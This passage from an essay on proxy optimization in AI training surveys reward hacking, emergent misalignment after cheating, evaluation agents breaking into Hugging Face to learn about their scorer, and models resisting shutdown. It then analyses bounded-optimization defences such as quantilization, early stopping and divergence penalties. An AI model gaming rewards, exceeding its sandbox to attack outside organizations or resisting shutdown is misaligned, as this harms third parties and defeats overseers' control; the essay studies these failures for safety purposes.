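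That understanding is hard to control in advance. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses, and trained the model on them before it learned to cheat. The model seemed to accept the idea. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents or inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it.

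This makes weak failures more serious than they look. A developer might tolerate a loophole in a programming test because it wastes only a little effort, and end up with a model that behaves worse outside programming. The effect varies, though. The version of Claude Opus 4.8 that learned to seek reward showed none of the usual signs of emergent misalignment, even though it misbehaved severely in pursuit of a score.

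### Cheating in 2026

Cheating now also affects attempts to measure how capable models are. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust. Judging whether a system is strong enough to break a proxy requires an estimate of its ability, and here the scoring of cheating alone changes that estimate by a factor of more than 20.

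The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

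This was a strong failure. Hugging Face would have been better off if nobody had run the evaluation, and it had no part in choosing the proxy. The agents also went beyond gaming a visible test, since they attacked a real organization to learn about their score. They did this during an evaluation, which suggests that a concern with scoring can persist outside training. That inference depends on METR's reading of their motives, and a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal why it acts. But if the reading is right, the event counts against using Turner's distinction to conclude that trained models will ignore the measures applied to them. The agents may not have wanted reward for its own sake, but they still did harm to get information about a score.

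### Survival so far as evidence

None of these failures was a catastrophe. The example below shows how much that should reassure someone who starts out thinking that three views about the proxies developers use in AI training are equally likely. The figures are only illustrative.

| View | Probability beforehand | Chance of no catastrophe so far, if the view is true | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
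| Today's training already breaks the proxies catastrophically | 33.3% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Only much stronger systems will break them catastrophically | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |
| No system will break them catastrophically | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |

The absence of a catastrophe nearly rules out the view that today's training is already enough to cause one. It is also evidence against the claim that the smallest error in a proxy must lead to disaster, and it lowers the probability that proxies will eventually break catastrophically from 67% to 52%. But the two views about stronger systems remain equally likely, because under both we would expect no catastrophe yet.

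Only evidence about how the failures change as systems improve could separate these views. If models of increasing ability kept cheating at the same low rate on comparable tasks, or if each repair to a proxy kept working on the next model, that would support the optimistic view. The increase in gaming after reasoning training and the attack on Hugging Face count somewhat against it, but they don't settle the matter, since stronger models also come with better tests and more careful developers.

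As with firms, the systems have avoided disaster partly because their reach was limited and people could correct them quickly. OpenAI could restore an older version of ChatGPT in a day, but people would have less time to correct a system that controlled a power grid or could prevent its own withdrawal.

Good behaviour in ordinary use also becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognizing when someone is scoring them. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on hackable tasks, and a user who asked it everyday questions might have had no reason to distrust it. A developer therefore can't learn much about such a model from satisfied users, and would have to look for the situations in which it behaves differently.

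## Reading the objection as a demand to limit optimization

Most proxies in use have avoided disaster because something limited how hard people optimized them, somebody corrected them in time, or their errors could do little damage. China's Great Leap Forward had none of these safeguards. This record supports a more careful version of the objection. If a proposal has a capable system optimize a fixed proxy without limit, its proposer owes at least one of the following:

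- a bound on the optimization, with a reason to think that the proxy holds up within it,
- a way to revise the proxy before its errors do damage that nobody can undo,
- a reason to think that its errors are harmless however hard the system optimizes.

This version of the objection assumes only that unlimited optimization of a fixed proxy goes wrong often enough, and badly enough, that someone should explain why it won't in this case. The experiments in which performance on the true goal rose and then fell are enough to support that assumption, which is weaker than the claim that every proxy breaks.

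The demand is also reasonable outside AI. A school district owes some account of why its test scores won't ruin education, and many districts can give one. For the bonus scheme in Andhra Pradesh, the account could be that the bonuses were small and the examiners came from outside. The English hospital targets had no such safeguard for follow-up appointments, and patients in Bristol lost their sight. So the demand identifies where the harm occurred, which "every proxy breaks" could not do.

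It also distinguishes between AI proposals.

| Proposal | Answer the proposer could give | What someone should check |
|---|---|---|
| Train a program to play Breakout for points | It can't affect anything outside the game | Whether it really has no outside access |
| Keep the best of 16 answers from a language model | No answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as before | How often the model writes harmful answers unaided |
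| Train a chatbot on a reward model that developers rebuild every month | Developers correct errors within a month | Whether they would notice the errors, and what a month of them costs |
| Train an agent to run a power grid on a fixed reward model until its score stops rising | None so far | Nothing yet, because the proposer still owes an answer |

If a proposer doesn't answer the objection, nobody has given a good reason to go ahead, but that doesn't show the proposal would end badly. An objector who would reject any possible answer is again claiming that every proxy breaks. A proposer can't just promise to be careful, because nobody can check that promise.

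The demand also doesn't require stopping optimization altogether, since by Goldilocks' Law even a poor proxy can be worth optimizing a little. Maier and colleagues want a principled limit for general-purpose AI. Whether any such limit works depends on how it restricts the system and what its designer has to know.

### Choosing at random from the best few

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a form of bounded optimization that she called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the original weights. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions the person might have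 taken.

Every action in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all other actions become impossible. So for any kind of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would have caused. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or where the proxy is wrong.

No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a harm that came only from that action would exceed the limit. A method therefore does best by making the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely, as a quantilizer does.

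Suppose a person's ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a million. The table gives the highest risk the guarantee allows, assuming that the risks of separate actions are independent.

| q | Risk per action, at most | Risk over 10,000 actions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

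A quantilizer reaches these limits only if all the disastrous actions score in the top fraction. If the proxy's ranking were unrelated to danger, the risk would stay at one in a million per action. But the objection is about proxies that favour dangerous actions, so the worst case matters. In that case, with q at 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% over 10,000 actions would require a base distribution in which fewer than one in 100 million actions is disastrous.

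Quantilizing each action separately gives less protection against disasters that require a combination of actions. If a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and a person makes each one time in 100, the person would cause it once in 10²⁰ attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 at each step could make all ten choices with certainty. If it chose among whole ten-step plans instead, the risk would rise by at most a factor of 100, but it would have only 6.6 bits of selection for the whole plan rather than for each step. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that they can have trouble when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. In the second case, a person's large benefits and large harms may roughly cancel, but a quantilizer might multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

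This limits what a quantilizer can be used for. If only one in a trillion of the plans a person might come up with would cure some disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to have a good chance of finding a cure. If one plan in a million is disastrous, the guarantee is worthless at that q. Quantilization works well only when good plans are much more common than disasters among the things people already do.

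Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In one, which used a simulated hopping robot, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward and the true goal was to stay up and travel. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In video pinball, the proxy was the score, and the true goal was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the third game, the true goal was for a car to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the optimizing agent parked on the right-hand hill.

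The quantilizers did better than the optimizing agents in all three games. They did somewhat worse than imitation of all the human play in two games, and the strictest quantilizer, with q at 0.01, did much better than imitation only in the hopping game. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for the optimizers but mostly not for imitation. Limited data may be part of the reason, since the pinball experiment had only 380 recorded games, and the top 1% of them is about four.

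Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. It holds if the proxy underrates actions by no more than a fixed amount, even if it badly overrates some. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, the human play might be acceptable on average only because some low-scoring actions are excellent. A quantilizer discards those actions, so only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

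It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer at scale. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems calls training one an open problem. For moderate q, a simple substitute is to keep the best of many samples from a trusted model. With 100 samples, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the model, because each sample has only its original chance of being that output. A q of one in a trillion would take about a trillion samples.

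### Stopping when progress slows

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, but no trusted distribution. Suppose the next step of training makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further away, so the step might lower the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90°. The sum exceeds 90° when cos φ, the step's gain on the proxy as a fraction of the largest gain possible for a step of that length, falls below sin θ, and the rule stops training at that point.

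The walker is told to go east but wants to go north-east, so θ is 45° and she should stop when 100 metres of walking takes her less than 71 metres east. In open country she gets the full 100 metres east and keeps going. Along the fence she gets only 50, so she stops. For every 100 metres she would have walked along the fence, stopping saves her from losing 26 metres of progress north-east if the fence runs mostly south, but she misses out on 97 metres of progress if it runs mostly north. The rule stops her in both cases because it uses only how far east she gets.

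When the rule was given the true angle, it prevented every fall in true reward in the small worlds that Karwowski and colleagues tested. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Full optimization did no harm in four fifths of the cases, so the rule often stopped runs that would have gone well. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

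Overestimating θ makes the agent stop too soon and lose some reward, while underestimating it can be as bad as having no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. Applying the rule also requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of resources to estimate for a large system. They did not test the rule on a language model.

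### Penalizing distance from the starting model

Developers who train language models on a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training then maximizes

expected U − β · KL,

where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The hope is that the model stays where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. However small the permitted KL divergence, some model within it has an average proxy score as high as you like.

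For example, the error from earlier exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A model that produces such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average error about 15 points higher, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Another model could produce errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs. Its average error rises by the same 15 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, so the penalty is smaller for the rarer and more extreme hack.

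KL divergence has this weakness because it uses a logarithm, which grows slowly. Chi-squared divergence leaves out the logarithm. It averages how many times more likely each output has become, minus one:

χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.

A quantilizer limits the largest increase. The table compares a quantilizer with a model that behaves as before except for one rare output.

| Change to the original model | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest increase in any output's probability |
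|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 99 | 100 times |
| A one-in-a-million output now comes up 1% of the time | 0.08 nats | 100 | 10,000 times |

The second model has changed very little as measured by KL divergence, but if the rare output is a disaster, that model is 100 times as dangerous as the quantilizer could be.

The practical importance of the heavy-tailed result is less clear. The models in the proof act almost exactly like the original, so they usually produce as much true value, and the failure is weak. But this assumes that true value is light-tailed. If a few outputs could do enormous harm, the same argument applies to the harm, and a tight KL limit doesn't cap it.

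Kwa and colleagues also grant that ordinary training may never find these models, since many others score well too. They are more worried when developers adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do. If a system can change the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme its hacks are, then more extreme hacks raise its score without using more of the KL budget. Once the score is large, the system does better by giving up quality and using that part of the budget on hacks than by hacking less often.

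They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also gave Starling 16,000 texts that a chatbot had written. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. They also searched for outputs that Starling would overrate. A chatbot that used the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from its starting point but would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Selecting high-scoring answers would gain far more at that distance.

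This suggests that KL penalties avoid the heavy-tailed problem for reward models like these. But these models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Light tails also don't guarantee safety when the error depends on the true value, as it probably does. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked so well.

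Developers could also cap the reward to remove the heavy tail, but this can make the proxy worse. A trading system with a capped reward has no incentive to distinguish large gains or losses from enormous ones.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing chi-squared divergence instead. If an error has standard deviation σ under the original model, then by a standard inequality a chi-squared divergence of χ² can raise its average by at most σ√χ². For the 1/x³ error, a rise of 15 points needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, whereas the same rise is possible with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The bound on the average is useless if σ is infinite, as it is for even heavier tails. The penalty also protects less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A chi-squared divergence of 99 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million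 disaster to about 1%, compared with one in 10,000 for the quantilizer.

What the penalty compares also matters. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective. For example, slightly different steering each second can take a car off the road even though every turn of the wheel looks normal. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalizing changes in which states the system visits, but Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on states has the same weakness with heavy tails.

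### Several proxies and changing proxies

Developers can also train several reward models and give each output the lowest of their scores, so that a hack works only if every model scores it highly. Neth cites *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023), which tests this kind of technique.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reward models overrates 1% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three overrate only one bad answer in a million. But if one bad answer in 1,000 has a fault that all three miss, such as a confident tone that the human raters also liked, then all three overrate at least one in 1,000. A system that searches thousands of answers will probably find one, and adding reward models trained on the same raters' judgements won't help. Taking the lowest score also rejects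 more good answers, about 14% if each of the three models independently rejects 5%. Neth's main reservation is that even a set of proxies can leave something unmeasured.

Revising the proxy is the other way to meet the demand. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if, at each stage, the designer chooses a proxy that covers two attributes, the one where extra resources would add most to the true goal and the one where they would add least, while the others stay fixed. Resources then move from the second to the first, and the state converges to the best possible one.

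Suppose their recommender system starts with revenue at 8, engagement quality at 5, diversity at 3 and community well-being at 1.4, for a total of about 17.4 out of a possible 20. The right proxy at this stage consists of revenue and well-being. Trading revenue for well-being brings both to about 5.7 and the total to about 19.5. But well-being is the hardest of the four to measure. Neth makes the general point that the method requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the true goal, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

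Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is to stop when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires less, because you never have to say how much better or worse things are. He doesn't claim that it finds the best outcome, or even that it beats doing nothing, since things could get worse from the start.

The outcome depends heavily on how soon people learn that the true goal has begun to fall. In Neth's two-feature world, an optimizer that starts with x and y both at 3 raises the true goal from 6 to about 6.6 and then lowers it. Suppose the optimizer raises x by 0.05 a month. If people learn of the decline six months late, the true goal is about 6.3 when they stop, still above where it started. If they learn of it a year late, it is about 5.0, which is a strong failure. Doubling the optimizer's speed has the same effect as doubling the delay, so a warning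 that comes soon enough for a government policy may come too late for a fast AI system.

Neth adds that people may misread why things get better or worse. A natural disaster could make things worse while the proxy is helping, and good luck could hide a failing proxy. The method also fails if the system resists being switched off. He mentions some evidence that current language models resist this, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play. Still, he thinks getting AI systems to accept being switched off is easier than building the perfect proxy for every situation.

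### Objections to limits

All of these methods face the complaint that nobody knows the safe level of optimization in advance, but a designer doesn't always need to know it. A quantilizer instead requires an estimate of how often ordinary actions cause disasters, which may be easier to get than the point where a proxy breaks. By a standard statistical rule, three million actions without a disaster give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, provided that future actions come from the same distribution. Early stopping similarly requires an estimate of θ instead of the breaking point. Both quantities are still hard to estimate, and a KL budget has no such substitute, so developers mostly set it by trial and error. That is reasonable for a chatbot that they can withdraw in a day, but not for a system whose first serious failure they might be unable to recover from.

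Competition can keep developers from using a limit even if it works perfectly. In Karwowski and colleagues' small worlds, a rival who ignored the stopping rule would usually have done better. But restraint isn't always a competitive disadvantage. A developer who trains past the peak gets a worse product and loses money if customers notice. Firms that pay mostly fixed salaries also survive against rivals. However, no single developer gains much by preventing failures that customers can't see, that come late, or that harm other people. Limits on those failures probably need a law or an agreement that binds everyone.

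A limit on training may also fail to limit the trained system. A KL penalty restricts how far a model's outputs move on the training tasks, but its behavior elsewhere can still change a lot, as it did in the models that learned to cheat on programming problems and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. A trained model can also search during use. If it works on a task for days, trying thousands of approaches and keeping whatever scores best, it applies a lot of optimization that the training penalty never measured. Developers can also cap the number of attempts and restrict what the system can reach. A quantilizer already limits choices during use, but its guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it means little if the base is a model that already pursues something harmful.

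Limiting the score a system aims for constrains it less than limiting the means it can use. A system that only has to reach a certain target might still take drastic steps to make sure it does, and building a second system that optimizes without limit could be an effective one. MIRI replies that this problem applies to an agent that only has to reach a target, but not necessarily to a quantilizer. If people in the base distribution almost never hand their decisions to an unlimited optimizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. This reply weakens as handing decisions to AI systems becomes more common. In a company whose engineers start large training runs every week, launching a new optimizer would no longer be rare in the base distribution.

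Finally, a stopping rule is itself a proxy. The KL budget stands in for staying where the reward model is accurate, and a passed safety test stands in for being safe. If every proxy broke under any amount of optimization, no stopping rule would be reliable. But a proxy fails only when something optimizes against it hard enough, and a designer has some control over that. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. It is a useful check for a developer who runs it once. But a developer who keeps retraining until some version passes is optimizing against the test, and if every version is unsafe, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes within 20 independent attempts. Developers therefore need to limit how many versions they put through the same test, and to keep some tests that never influence training.
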